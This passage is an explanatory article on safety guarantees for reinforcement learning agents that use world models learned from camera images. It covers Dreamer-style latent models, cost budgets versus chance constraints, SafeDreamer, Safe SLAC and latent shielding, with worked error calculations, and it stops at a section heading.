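# Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning agents that rely on world models learned from images

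## What does it mean to be safe inside a learned world model?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) respond, and the agent receives a numerical reward based on the result. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action from what it has observed, to collect more reward. Some agents also learn a world model, a neural network that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. Such an agent can test actions in the model without carrying them out, which saves data and avoids damage from mistakes. Safe reinforcement learning adds rules that the agent must follow while it pursues reward. The agent can use its world model to check whether an action would break these rules, but the check relies on predictions that can be wrong.

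A small wheeled robot has to cross a room to its charging dock without touching a box somewhere on the floor. Its only sensor while driving is a camera. A single image doesn't give the robot all the information it needs, because the box may be behind the robot and a still picture doesn't show speed. For this reason, *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) treats control from images as a partially observed problem. The environment has a hidden state, which here consists of the positions and speeds of the robot and the box. The current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. The camera image depends on the state, and the policy has to choose each action using only the images and actions so far. In one of the paper's test tasks, the camera is fixed and a cart can roll out of view.

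The safety rule is expressed as a constraint cost, a number the environment returns at every time step. Here it is 1 if the robot is touching the box in the real room, which is a violation, and 0 otherwise. Something or someone has to supply this signal during training. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) assumes a labelling function that indicates at each step whether the rule has been broken. For the robot, this might be a bumper switch or a person who labels recordings. But the signal arrives only when the robot hits the box, and the robot needs a warning before then.

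### One step of the world model

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, and most of them describe details, such as the wallpaper or the grain of the floor, that don't affect where the robot will be next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual argument against predicting images directly, which is that it can require a lot of computation and is unnecessary. A latent world model instead uses an encoder to compress the images and actions so far into a short vector, the latent state, and learned dynamics to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. He and colleagues used a latent state of 230 numbers for a grid world with 64 by 64 colour images.

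The standard design is the recurrent state-space model, or RSSM, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in 2018 and which the later Dreamer agents use. Suppose the robot has just carried out the action aₜ₋₁, a slight turn to the left. A recurrent network first updates a memory:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

No chance enters here, and no new image. The model then produces the other part of the latent state, a random part z, in two versions. The encoder draws one version with the new image xₜ in hand, and the dynamics predictor draws the other from the memory alone:

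zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)  (inferred with the image)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)  (predicted without it)

The memory together with either version makes up a latent state. The design needs both the memory and the randomness. Without the randomness, the model could predict only one future, although a box on castors might roll either way. Hafner and colleagues add that a planner can then easily exploit the model's inaccuracies. Without the memory, the model has trouble carrying information over many steps, such as the position of a box that left the picture two seconds ago.

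Training pulls together the predicted latent state and the one inferred with the image. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between them. It is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they become more different. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the paper on DreamerV3, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) use it in two loss terms. One, with weight 1, moves the prediction towards the version inferred with the image. The other, with weight 0.1, moves the encoder towards latent states that the dynamics can predict. With these terms alone, the encoder could minimise the loss by giving every image the same latent state, which would be useless. To prevent this, a further loss requires the latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. For the same reason,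 Hafner and colleagues switch off both KL terms whenever the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

None of the outputs described so far concerns the box, so safe variants add one more to the network. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a predictor of the constraint cost and trains it together with the rest of the model. Latent shielding, a method by He and colleagues, adds a classifier that labels latent states as safe or unsafe, and gives the violation class a weight of three in its loss. Both learn from examples, so the robot has to bump into the box some number of times before either output is informative. He and colleagues call this a necessary sacrifice unless pre-training is possible.

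Once trained, the model can predict ahead without new camera images. It starts from a latent state inferred with the latest image. At each step, it takes an action as input, updates the memory, samples ẑ, and uses the result as the starting point for the next step. The resulting sequence, commonly about fifteen steps long, is called an imagined rollout. PlaNet, the agent of the 2018 paper, uses these rollouts to search at every time step for the action sequence with the best predicted outcome, while DreamerV3 uses them to train its policy beforehand and then acts without searching. A safe agent also checks the predicted cost at each imagined step.

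While the robot drives, each new image corrects the latent state. During an imagined rollout no image arrives, so an error at step three becomes part of the input to step four. The KL terms also score predictions only one step ahead. The 2018 paper points out that, when a model has limited capacity, the version that predicts best one step ahead is generally not the one that predicts best over many steps. It proposed a multi-step loss as a remedy, although its final RSSM agent did not need it. The model also predicts the cost in an imagined rollout. It can therefore miss a collision by placing the robot to the left of the box when the robot would really hit it, or by predicting the contact correctly but labelling it harmless.

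### A budget or a probability

We need to define what "safe" requires before asking whether the robot is safe in the model or in the room. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common formulations, two of which matter most here.

In the more popular formulation of safety, the agent maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total cost of an episode at or below a set limit. It is popular partly because a sum of costs has the same mathematical form as a sum of rewards, so methods built for one carry over to the other. The other formulation, which control theorists call a joint chance constraint, limits the probability that the system enters an unsafe state at any time within a given number of steps, called the horizon.

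Two robots with the same average cost can have very different probabilities of a violation. Suppose the budget is 2 per episode, the limit that Huang and colleagues set in place of the customary 25 in a benchmark whose episodes last 1,000 steps. One robot drives 100 episodes. In 98 it never touches the box, and in the other two it wedges itself against the box for 100 steps each time. Its total cost is 200 and its average is 2, so it meets the budget despite having a serious collision in 2 episodes out of 100. Another robot brushes the box for exactly two steps in every episode. It also averages 2 and meets the budget, but its probability of a violation is 100%.

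The right formulation depends on the harm. A budget suits harm that adds up, such as tyre wear. In one racing task, Huang and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each step in which a wheel skids. If the first contact does the damage, as it would if the box were a child, the operator needs the probability of any contact.

A limit on expected cost can be converted into a limit on the probability of a violation, but not the reverse. The probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of time steps in violation, and Wachi and colleagues use this to show that a suitable budget is a conservative substitute for a chance constraint. The robot's cost counts exactly those steps, so a budget of 2 guarantees only that the probability is at most 2, which is true of any probability. To guarantee a probability of at most 1% this way, the operator would have to set the budget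 at 0.01, or an average of one step of contact per hundred episodes. The guarantee also requires an undiscounted sum, but many algorithms discount later costs. At DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 per step, a collision at step 500 adds only about 0.22 to the total, so a discounted budget of 0.01 can allow late collisions with a probability above 1%.

A definition of safety also has to specify when the rule must hold. Wachi and colleagues separate algorithms that guarantee safety during training from those that guarantee it only after learning has converged. An agent that learns what a violation looks like by committing some cannot guarantee safety during training, even if it becomes safe later.

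### What classical shielding takes as given

Some methods do guarantee safety from the first time step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) developed classical shielding for learning agents. A component called a shield uses a model to look ahead, and either removes unsafe actions from the agent's list or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The agent can use any learning algorithm. The guarantee holds because the designer provides, at the start, a safety rule written in a formal language and an abstraction of the environment.

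An abstraction is a coarse, finite description of what the environment might do. It does not need probabilities, but it must be conservative, meaning that it allows every sequence of events that can happen in the real environment. The shield comes from a game in which the environment player picks any event the abstraction allows and the system player picks actions. The shield permits only actions after which the system player can still obey the rule forever, whatever the environment player does.

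Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second; between 0 and 1 litres flow out. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield keeps the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow would add 6 litres, enough to fill the tank from 94.

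Their correctness proof shows that the system can break the rule only after the environment has done something that the abstraction excludes. If that happens, the game counts as won for the system player, and the shield guarantees nothing from then on. So even classical shielding assumes that the environment stays within the abstraction. The guarantee is strong because an engineer can often defend this assumption. For example, 2 litres per second may be a physical property of the pipe.

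Now suppose that a learner estimates the inflow from recordings in which it never exceeded 1.5 litres per second. At that rate, three seconds add at most 4.5 litres, so a shield computed from this estimate lets the valve open at 95 litres. In the estimated model, the level peaks at 99.5 litres and the rule holds in every possible case. In the real tank, the pipe delivers 2 litres per second, the level reaches 101 litres, and the tank overflows. The reasoning that produced the shield is correct for the estimated model, but that model underestimates the real inflow.

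The camera robot has this problem too, in a somewhat worse form. The tank has a gauge for its water level, but the robot has no gauge for its distance to the box, so it has to learn both how the world moves and what counts as contact. Latent shielding replaces the given abstraction with an RSSM and a safety classifier. He and colleagues say that safety under the true dynamics "is not guaranteed" and depends on how faithfully the model captures them.

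### Three kinds of claim

A safety result for such an agent can therefore take three forms, and each leaves the operator of the robot in a different position.

A model-relative guarantee is a statement about the learned model alone, such as "in the model, the expected cost of this policy is at most 2" or "no more than 1% of imagined rollouts of 15 steps touch the box." SafeDreamer's constraint has this form, since it bounds the expected cost over futures that the world model generates. From such a guarantee, the operator may conclude that the planner or the training procedure worked as intended on the problem it was given, but not that the real robot is safe or dangerous. Running a million imagined rollouts would measure the model's 1% more precisely, but it wouldn't make the model match the room any better. If the operator then sends the robot across the real floor and counts collisions,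 that count is evidence about the room, but the guarantee contributes nothing to it.

A conditional guarantee holds in the environment as long as the model's error stays below a stated size. The usual measure of this error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that if the model's prediction of the next state is within α of the truth from every state, the predicted and true distributions over states differ by at most αt after t steps. *RECREG* (2026) gives a similar result for shields. If the error is at most ε/H for every state and action, a look-ahead of H steps in the learned model estimates the probability of a violation to within ε. With an error of 0.002 per step and a look-ahead of 15 steps, ε is 0.03, so if the model's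 estimate of the chance of touching the box is 1%, the true chance is at most 4%.

The operator can apply this result to the real robot only once someone has established the 0.002 bound. That bound has to hold at every state, including those the robot has never visited, whereas the training loss is an average over recorded experience. A low loss also doesn't guarantee a small enough α. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence. DreamerV3 stops reducing the divergence at 1 nat, for which the inequality gives a bound of 0.71, about 350 times the error in the example. The true error may be far smaller, because part of that divergence comes from new information in the image that no model could have predicted, but the loss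 doesn't separate this part from the model's error. These results also compare two sets of dynamics over the same states, while the robot's model runs on latent states and the box is in a real room. Applying the results to the robot therefore requires the further assumption that the latent state and the safety classifier keep track of real contact.

A calibrated guarantee also concerns the environment, but it uses measured errors instead of an assumed error bound, and it holds with a stated probability. One way to obtain it is a procedure called conformal calibration. Suppose the operator takes 199 recorded drives that were not used in training and notes the model's largest overestimate of the distance to the box in each. If the 190th smallest of these errors is 8 centimetres, the operator requires a predicted clearance of more than 8 centimetres throughout. On a new drive, the model's error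 will exceed 8 centimetres with a probability of at most 5%. This holds however poor the model is, though a worse model leads to a wider margin.

The operator may then conclude that the margin will cover the model's error on at least 95% of drives, and that on those drives the robot will not touch the box if it keeps the margin. The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets and new drives, so it does not guarantee the same coverage for tomorrow's drive past a particular table leg. It also depends on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new drive in among the 199 old ones would not change their joint distribution. A different floor or a dimmer lamp can break that condition, and so can the safety margin itself, because a robot that keeps its distance takes routes that the recorded drives did not.

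## How do constrained Dreamer agents limit cost when they see only images?

The most direct way to use a predicted cost is to train a policy or plan actions to keep it low. SafeDreamer (Huang et al., ICLR 2024) does this with the cost predictor described above. Of its three variants, BSRP-Lag trains a policy on imagined rollouts, then acts without searching, as DreamerV3 does. OSRP and OSRP-Lag search for a plan at every time step, as PlaNet does.

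All three work on the same constrained problem:

maximise J^R_φ(π) subject to J^C_φ(π) ≤ b

Here π is the policy, J^R_φ is the expected discounted total reward, J^C_φ is the expected discounted total cost, and b is the budget. The subscript φ stands for the parameters of the learned world model. Both expectations are taken over trajectories that start in a real environment state and continue with states predicted by the model. For the camera robot, the model predicts the driving and any contact with the box from a real starting position.

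### Training a policy on imagined cost

BSRP-Lag trains on imagined rollouts of 15 steps, which start from recorded images and follow the current policy.

Fifteen steps are a small part of a 1,000-step episode, so the agent also trains two critics. A critic is a network that estimates, from a latent state, the discounted total still to come. One critic does this for reward and the other for cost. The cost estimate for an imagined state sₜ combines the predicted costs along the rollout with the critic's output V:

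C̄(sₜ) = c(sₜ) + γ[(1 − w) V(sₜ₊₁) + w C̄(sₜ₊₁)]

At the last imagined step, C̄ equals the cost critic's estimate, V. The discount factor γ is 0.997 and the mixing weight w is 0.95. A weight near 1 makes C̄ depend more on the predicted costs along the rollout and less on the critic. The critic learns to predict C̄, which depends partly on the critic's own earlier estimates. Costs are zero at most steps, which makes a single number hard to learn, so the critic outputs probabilities over a fixed set of values on a logarithmic scale.

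A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the budget into a price:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J^R_φ(π) − λ (J^C_φ(π) − b)

The multiplier is the amount of reward that the agent will give up to avoid one unit of predicted cost. At λ = 0 the agent ignores cost. While predicted cost is above the budget, the minimisation raises λ, and the policy shifts towards caution. Once predicted cost falls below the budget, λ drifts back down. BSRP-Lag uses the update

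λ ← max(0, λ + μ(C̄ − b))

where μ is a step size that never shrinks during training. It also adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. With μ = 1, a budget of 2 and a predicted cost of 2.5, a multiplier of 0.01 rises to 0.51.

The agent computes the C̄ in this update from imagined rollouts. Real episodes affect λ only indirectly, by supplying data for retraining the world model. If the robot pushes against the box for ten steps in a real episode while the model predicts a cost of 1, λ keeps decreasing until retraining has corrected the prediction.

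In this variant, Huang and colleagues sum the cost returns over the imagined steps when they update the policy and the multiplier, because they found that an average left the agent further from zero cost. The same budget of 2 is therefore stricter than it looks, and here too it is not an estimate of the cost the robot will incur in a real episode.

### Searching for a plan at every step

OSRP uses a constrained cross-entropy search, which repeatedly samples plans and narrows the sampling around the best ones. It begins with a normal distribution for each of the next 15 actions, draws 500 action sequences and runs each through the world model. For each sequence it adds up the predicted cost over the H imagined steps, C_H, and scales the sum to an episode of length L:

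C′ = (C_H / H) · L

A plan passes if C′, its predicted cost scaled up to a full episode, is below the episode budget b. With a planning horizon H of 15 steps, an episode length L of 1,000 steps and b = 2, the predicted cost over the whole plan must stay under 0.03. A single step of contact, predicted at its full cost of 1, gives a C′ of about 67, so the budget rules out almost any plan with predicted contact within 15 steps.

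Small errors in the cost predictor matter at this scale, because an average output of 0.002 per step uses up the whole budget. Huang and colleagues chose a budget of 2 instead of 0 because a slightly inaccurate predictor gives small positive costs even in completely safe states. With a budget of 0, it might reject every plan, and the search would then fail to converge.

The ranking rule depends on how many plans pass. The designer sets a minimum number, N_s.

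- If fewer than N_s plans pass, OSRP ranks all 500 by predicted cost alone, lowest C′ first, and ignores reward.
- If at least N_s pass, it discards the others and ranks the passing plans by predicted reward.

The search then fits new means and spreads to the top-ranked sequences and samples again. After six rounds, it draws one sequence from the final distribution, and the robot carries out that sequence's first action. The search starts again when the next image arrives.

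The planner always produces an action, even if every plan it finds leads into the box. In that case, the robot follows something close to the plan with the least predicted contact. The algorithm also doesn't check the final sequence it draws against the budget, which can matter when the best plans take different routes. If half of them pass the box on the left and half on the right, their mean goes straight at it, although later rounds will usually settle on one side.

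The search also needs 45,000 latent predictions to choose one action (six rounds of 500 plans with 15 steps each). The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that replanning offers no protection when the delay is longer than the time left to intervene.

A plan can avoid contact for 15 steps and still leave the robot moving too fast to stop at step 16. OSRP-Lag therefore ranks the plans that pass the cost check by J^R − λC̄, where C̄ includes the critic's estimate of cost beyond the horizon. A controller sets the multiplier λ based on the cost of the last real episode. Its main term is 0.1 times the excess over the limit, and further terms respond to rising cost. The published settings cap λ at 0.1. An episode one unit over the limit already reaches this cap, so real costs of 3 and 300 produce the same multiplier.

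In one baseline, Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of search inside the true simulator, which eliminated model error, but without a critic to estimate costs beyond the short planning horizon. The planner still struggled to stay safe in a task with moving obstacles. They attribute this to the missing cost critic, but the baseline also sampled only 150 plans per round, so a less thorough search may have contributed.

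### Safe SLAC learns from real sequences

An agent can also use a latent world model without training on imagined rollouts. In *Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic*, Lee, Nagabandi and colleagues (2019) separated learning a compact representation of images from learning the task. Their agent, SLAC, uses the model to infer latent states and then applies ordinary reinforcement learning to them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) added a constraint to SLAC and called the result Safe SLAC.

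Safe SLAC trains its latent model to predict the next image, reward and cost, so that the latent state contains information about safety. The policy and critics learn from latent states that the model infers from recorded ten-step sequences. A safety critic Q^c estimates the discounted cost that follows an action, and the policy maximises estimated reward minus λQ^c, plus a term that keeps its actions varied. Each latent state comes from real images, so training avoids the errors that build up over fifteen imagined steps, but errors in the encoder and the critic can still affect it.

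The multiplier λ follows the undiscounted cost of real training episodes, rising when an episode costs more than the budget and falling when it costs less. Hogewind and colleagues also considered setting λ from the safety critic's average prediction, as earlier work had done. In their experiments, the critic's bias was large enough to prevent the agent from learning a safe policy, and standard bias corrections did not fix it. They therefore used the critic only to identify costly actions for the policy.

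Safe SLAC stayed within a cost limit of 25 per episode on five of six simulated navigation tasks, tested with three random seeds and ten episodes per evaluation. On the sixth, DoggoGoal1, in which a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, the average cost ended slightly above 25. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate greatly improved safety but reduced the reward. The result therefore depends on this learning rate, which someone has to tune by looking at real cost.

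The policy stayed safe on PointPush1 but barely improved at its task. The robot pushes a box that blocks its camera, so it has to rely on its latent state for everything behind the box. Agents with other sensors earned much more reward on this task.

### What the budget limits

SafeDreamer constrains only the cost that its world model predicts, and it does not guarantee that even this cost stays within the budget. Lagrangian training pushes predicted cost towards the budget without certifying that it gets there, and the online planner can execute a plan that exceeds it. To state that "in the model, the expected cost is at most 2", someone would have to freeze the trained policy, run it repeatedly in the model and average the cost.

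The real-cost feedback in OSRP-Lag and Safe SLAC helps in practice when the model underestimates cost. If the model consistently predicts half the true cost, a multiplier based on real episodes will rise until the agent becomes more careful. But the feedback arrives only after an episode ends, and it no longer adjusts the policy after training. Neither method bounds the model's error or gives a probability of exceeding the budget, so neither provides a conditional or a calibrated guarantee.

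The feedback also depends on the critic's predictions, because λ multiplies predicted cost. Suppose the robot keeps reversing into the box, but the critic assigns zero cost to reversing. Raising λ from 0.1 to 10 leaves the penalty for reversing at zero, though it makes the robot more cautious about hazards to which the critic already assigns a cost. Only new training data can correct the critic's estimate for reversing.

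The ablations in SafeDreamer fit this account, because changing the model changed the real cost even though the budget stayed the same. When Huang and colleagues removed the loss that trains the latent state to reconstruct the image, cost stopped falling on the task they tested. Enlarging the random part of the latent state lowered cost, and giving unsafe examples more weight in the cost predictor's loss could also help.

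### How nearly zero is "nearly zero cost"?

Huang and colleagues tested the vision version of SafeDreamer on five tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In four of them, a simple point robot had to reach goals in an easier layout, reach goals in a harder layout, push a box to a target, or press buttons among moving obstacles. In the fifth, a car robot that steers by driving two wheels independently had to reach goals. The agents received forward and rear camera views, and the cost limit was 2 per episode. The researchers ran each experiment five times and made the main comparison after 2 million training steps.

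The image-based baselines were unconstrained DreamerV3, Safe SLAC, and LAMBDA, an earlier Dreamer agent that judges cost pessimistically. BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA at 94.3% lower cost. On the easier goal task and the pushing task, SafeDreamer matched the reward of unconstrained DreamerV3 with cost close to zero. Reward matters here because every episode starts in a safe place, so a robot that never moves has zero cost.

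The comparison with the older agents is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues lowered the cost limit for LAMBDA and Safe SLAC from 25 to 2 and changed a few other settings, including how long each agent repeats an action. They say that Safe SLAC's cost levelled off because its world model was inaccurate. That may be right, but Hogewind and colleagues had already found that results were sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate at a limit of 25. No experiment tests whether the cost levelled off because the model was inaccurate or because the multiplier was tuned for a looser limit.

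The SafeDreamer paper gives absolute numbers for three more driving tasks. In Car-Racing, the cost again counts steps in which the car skids, and in MetaDrive it counts steps in which the car collides or leaves the road. In FormulaOne, the car has to avoid barriers and fences.

| Task and agent | Performance | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing, SafeDreamer | reward 763.1 | 0.04 |
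| Car-Racing, DreamerV3 | reward 775.1 | 580.1 |
| FormulaOne, SafeDreamer | reward 25.3 | 0.43 |
| FormulaOne, DreamerV3 | reward 32.2 | 56.36 |
| MetaDrive, SafeDreamer | 100% arrivals | 2.2 |
| MetaDrive, PPO with a shaped reward | 72% arrivals | 14.1 |

In MetaDrive, SafeDreamer's car reached its destination in all ten tests, but it averaged about two steps per episode in a collision or off the road. Training and testing used the same road, and MetaDrive also supplies sensor readings besides images. The constraint barely reduced reward in Car-Racing but reduced it by about a fifth in FormulaOne.

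In the Safety-Gymnasium experiments, each evaluation averages ten episodes of 1,000 steps, with the agent's networks held fixed. The average doesn't show how many episodes contain a violation. A score of 0.43 could come from about four steps of contact in a single episode. Even ten episodes without any contact are weak evidence that contact is unlikely, because an agent that hits something in 26% of its episodes would still complete ten in a row without contact about one time in twenty. Each of the five runs trains a different agent, so their episodes don't simply add up to fifty tests of one agent.

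The evaluation also leaves out costs incurred during training. Huang and colleagues measure those separately as a cost rate, the total cost divided by the number of training steps. A rate of 0.002 corresponds to the budget of 2 per 1,000 steps, but over 2 million steps it would amount to 4,000 steps in violation. They report safe behaviour from early in training but acknowledge that learning each task from scratch brings substantial costs. In their summary, they accurately limit the claim of nearly zero cost to costs "in final performance". Training costs may not matter to an operator who uses a simulator, but they include real collisions when the robot trains in a physical room.

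### Later agents

Several later agents try to incur less cost while learning on the real machine. In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) extend SafeDreamer by pretraining the world model and policy on recorded data, then fine-tuning them online. They argue that a Lagrangian constraint leaves some chance of violation, especially when the agent can't collect new data to correct its cost estimates. FOSP therefore uses a cost critic to estimate the future cost from each state. Where the estimate is zero, the policy maximises reward while keeping it at zero. Elsewhere, the policy minimises cost and tries to return to a zero-cost state. Cao and colleagues report nearly zero cost on five vision-only simulated tasks, and they also fine-tuned the agent on a real Franka robot arm. They call the constraint hard, but it relies on a learned critic to identify zero-cost states, so the claim depends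 on the critic's accuracy.

*VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains DreamerV3 offline for driving, using recorded bird's-eye-view images, and adds predictors for the cost and for the probability of being safe. Training offline avoids collisions while the agent practises, but the recordings must contain enough dangerous situations for the predictors to learn from.

*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses hidden hazards by training two world models at once. One learns from the agent's observations and the other from the simulator's full state, which includes whatever the camera can't see. The critics use the full state, while the policy uses only the observations. At deployment, the agent keeps only the policy and the observation-based model. A robot can thus learn from cost estimates that account for a box behind it, but it still has to infer the box's position from its camera once it is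 driving. The method requires a training environment that reveals the full state.

*SafeDojo* (2026) extends the idea beyond the compact Dreamer models. It uses a video world model to train a vision-language-action policy, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It learns the safety signal from data instead of using a hand-written one.

More accurate cost predictions may not be enough if the multiplier is badly set. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) tested this for teams of agents, on benchmarks that don't use camera input. On one continuous-control task, agents trained with a learned multiplier failed to meet a tight cost limit. They met it using the model's cost estimates when predicted cost had the same fixed weight as reward. This suggests that the multiplier was the weak point on that task, though the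 controlled tests covered only one task per benchmark.

*Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains two policies instead of one that compromises between reward and cost. The control policy is trained for reward, and the safe policy is trained to lower cost while imitating the control policy as far as it can. At every step, the agent predicts what would happen if it continued with the control policy. It adds the predicted cost of the current state to the predicted costs over the horizon, and switches to the safe policy if the sum exceeds the budget. A separate multiplier, based on the average real cost of the last 50 steps, adjusts how strongly training pushes the safe policy to avoid cost.

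Oseni and colleagues report image-based results for a point robot and a car that circle inside a boundary and incur a cost of 1 for every step outside it. Both reached near-zero cost within 1 million interactions, compared with 10 million for the model-free baselines. The experiments don't include SafeDreamer, so they can't show whether two policies work better than one. The agent decides when to switch to the safe policy by predicting only what would happen under the control policy. If the robot is already sliding towards the boundary, the agent switches without predicting whether the safe policy can stop in time.

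## How does a shield work when it looks ahead in a learned model?

The safety of a policy trained with a cost constraint depends entirely on what the policy has learned. A shield adds a check just before the agent acts. In latent shielding, He et al. run this check in the agent's own world model, which comes from an early version of Dreamer.

### Checking one action

The shield uses the RSSM's dynamics and the safety classifier. The classifier trains together with the rest of the network, so its errors also affect what the latent state represents.

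Suppose the camera robot is a short distance from the box and its policy proposes driving forward. The check has four steps:

1. The encoder infers the current latent state from the images so far.
2. Starting from that state, the model generates N imagined rollouts of H steps each. All of them begin with driving forward. After that, the policy chooses the actions, with a little random noise added so that the rollouts cover more than its favourite route.
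3. The classifier labels every predicted state. A rollout counts as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state.
4. The shield divides the number of unsafe rollouts by N. If the result is above a threshold ε, it overrides the action.

He and colleagues modelled latent shielding on bounded prescience shielding, which Giacobbe and colleagues proposed in 2021 for agents trained in computer simulations. The earlier method runs the true simulator ahead and tries every possible sequence of actions up to the horizon. Latent shielding tries only sequences that the policy is likely to choose, which saves computation and allows a longer horizon. As a result, its check estimates how often the robot will hit the box if the policy stays in charge after this action, but doesn't show whether the robot could still avoid the box by doing something else.

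### How often does a dangerous action pass?

Even with a perfect world model, a small sample of rollouts can give the shield a wrong estimate of the risk. For their image-based experiments, He et al. list N = 20 rollouts, a threshold of ε = 0.15 and H = 2. Three unsafe rollouts out of 20 is exactly 0.15, which isn't above the threshold, so the shield overrides the agent only when at least four are unsafe.

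Now take an action that leads to a violation with probability 0.3 inside the model, which is twice the threshold. On average, six of the 20 rollouts will be unsafe, but sometimes there will be three or fewer. The probability of that is

Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(20, k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.107

so the action passes about 11% of the time. The error also goes the other way. An action with a violation probability of 0.1 is within the limit, but the shield overrides it about 13% of the time.

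The threshold itself is uncertain, because the text of the paper says that ε fell linearly from 0.5 to 0.125 over the course of training in the same experiments. The difference matters a lot, as the chance of passing the check shows:

| Violation probability in the model | ε = 0.5 (override at 11 of 20) | ε = 0.15 (override at 4) | ε = 0.125 (override at 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 87% | 68% |
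| 0.3 | 98% | 11% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

If the text is right, the shield did very little early in training and was stricter at the end than the listed setting implies. A smaller inconsistency is that the paper's formula for the shielded policy accepts an action only if the estimated probability is below ε, while its algorithm overrides an action only if the probability is above ε. With ε = 0.15, the shield would override at three unsafe rollouts under the formula, but at four under the algorithm.

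### After an override

When the shield rejects an action, it checks the other actions until it finds one with a safe trajectory. If it finds none, the agent takes a random action. The more actions the shield checks, the more likely it is that a dangerous one passes by luck. The grid world in the experiments has five actions. If the four alternatives all had a violation probability of 0.3 and each faced the same test with 20 rollouts, at least one would pass about 36% of the time.

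The agent also has to learn from overrides, or its policy will keep proposing the same action. Whenever the shield intervenes or a real violation occurs, He and colleagues replace the reward for that step with a negative number. The policy gradually moves away from unsafe actions, and the shield intervenes less often.

Early in training, the shield can interfere with learning. A new classifier might label every state unsafe, and the shield would then keep the agent from collecting the experience that would correct the classifier. He and colleagues therefore introduce the shield gradually. In the grid world it is off for the first ten episodes, then on in every third episode, then in every second one from episode 20, and always on after episode 30. Over the first 100 training episodes, agents with this schedule consistently earned more reward than agents without it. The comparison covers only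 reward, so it doesn't show how many extra violations the delay caused. With 500 steps per episode, a robot trained this way would drive its first 5,000 steps without a shield.

### Latent shielding compared with the true simulator

In the grid world, the agent moves one square at a time towards randomly placed targets. Entering a red square is a violation. He et al. tested agents on one fixed grid and on a version that generates new grids, and averaged the results over five trained agents of each type. The unshielded agent is Dreamer.

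| | Latent shielding | Unshielded | Bounded prescience shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid, test violations per episode | 0.30 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Fixed grid, total training violations | 1,262 | 2,306 | 0 |
| Fixed grid, test reward | 15,067 | 13,148 | 12,468 |
| Generated grids, test violations per episode | 4.50 | 33.7 | 0 |
| Generated grids, total training violations | 14,018 | 15,309 | 0 |
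| Generated grids, test reward | 8,084 | 6,825 | 1,938 |

On both types of grid, latent shielding increased the reward and cut test violations to about one seventh of the unshielded agent's total. A shield that used the true simulator eliminated them. The grid world is deterministic and the agent can stop on any move, so it can always avoid violations once it knows where the red squares are and how it moves. The remaining violations under latent shielding must come from the learned shield, such as its dynamics, classifier, small sample or random backup action, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

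The shield's benefit during training was much smaller on generated grids. Violations fell by about 8%, but the standard deviation between agents was 1,852 with the shield and 4,686 without it. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that latent shielding protects an agent while it is still learning to recognise hazards in changing surroundings.

It also isn't clear how much of the improvement at test time comes from the shield. Only the shielded agents received the extra punishment during training, although the grid world's own reward already includes a penalty of 40 for entering a red square. One could isolate the shield's effect by testing the trained agents with the shield switched off.

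When He and colleagues decoded the world models' predictions into images, the predictions of the agent with access to the simulator were less accurate than those of the latent shielding agent, which predicted ten frames correctly in the example shown. The researchers suggest that the agent with simulator access struggled to represent unsafe states because it never entered any. Any shield that learns from violations has this problem, because the more violations it prevents, the fewer new examples its classifier gets.

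A further experiment used two numbers as observations, a car's distance from a cliff and its speed. At each step, the controls could stick and repeat the previous action. When they stuck half the time, latent shielding averaged 0.18 violations per episode, bounded prescience shielding, which looks ahead in the true simulator, averaged 0.22, and the unshielded agent averaged 0.54. Results varied too much to rank the two shields. Even a true simulator doesn't guarantee zero violations when the environment is random and the look-ahead is limited, because the car may already be going too fast to stop when a fall comes within the horizon.

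He et al. state that their framework "loses the formal safety guarantees" of classical shielding, and they leave open whether anyone can build a verifiable version. When the shield allows an action, that is evidence only that a violation is unlikely in the model. One practical advantage of the model over a network that outputs only a risk score is that an engineer can decode the imagined rollouts behind an override and see what the shield predicted.

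### Looking past the end of the rollout

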